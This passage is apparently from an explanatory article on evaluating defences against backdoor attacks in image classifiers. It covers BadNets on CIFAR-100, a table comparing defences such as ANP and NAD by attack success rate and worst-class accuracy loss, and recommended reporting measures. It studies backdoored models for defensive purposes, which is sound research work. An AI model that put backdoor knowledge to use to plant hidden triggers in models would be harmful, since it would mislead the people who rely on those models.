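Song and colleagues summarise the damage with two numbers, the loss in the worst class and the average loss in the worst-affected fifth of the classes. A class that improves counts as zero loss. The table shows their results for BadNets on CIFAR-100. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, so every method appears at its best by the usual measures.

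| Method | ASR | Overall change (points) | Average loss, worst fifth | Loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| D3 | 2.06% | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 |
| NAD | 0.94% | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 |

ANP ranks third on overall accuracy and last on worst-class accuracy. Its worst class was the attacker's target in all three repetitions. Pruning may have removed neurons that the model needs to recognise real members of that class, so it predicts the label less often, which would also lower the ASR. Corrected accuracy doesn't measure this damage if it leaves out the target class, so the results have to include clean accuracy on that class.

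Checking only the target class isn't enough, because in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, it was never the worst-affected class. Different methods also tended to damage different classes.

Some of the smaller losses may be chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class. If a harmless treatment changes the result on 20 of them, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, the net change for a class has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The worst of 100 classes would then lose about 11 points by luck. Losses of 14 or 16 points are not far above that, but a loss of 52 points is. The average over the worst fifth is less sensitive to a single unlucky class, but it also selects the unluckiest results. Treating a never-poisoned twin and calculating the same two numbers would show how much loss to expect without a backdoor.

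### What to print

Abad and colleagues recommend running every defence on a model without a backdoor and reporting the resulting clean accuracy, which most of the papers they surveyed don't discuss. They also found that some defences run more slowly on such models, so running times are worth recording for models with and without backdoors. The table lists measures that cover the problems above.

| Measure | Models | What it can reveal |
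|---|---|---|
| ASR before and after treatment, without the target class | Victim and twin | An attack that never worked, or a twin with a backdoor |
| Corrected accuracy before and after | Victim and twin | A trigger that still causes mistakes |
| Clean accuracy before and after, with gains shown as negative costs | Victim and twin | An undertrained victim, or a cost unrelated to the backdoor |
| Accuracy loss in the target class, the worst class and the worst fifth | Victim and twin | Damage that the overall average hides |
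| Successful runs out of all runs, with the ASR and accuracy limits | Victim | Ruined models and unreliable methods |
| Running time, including tuning | Victim and twin | A method too slow to use |

Readers who want a DER can calculate it from the ASRs and clean accuracies, but they can't recover those figures from a DER.
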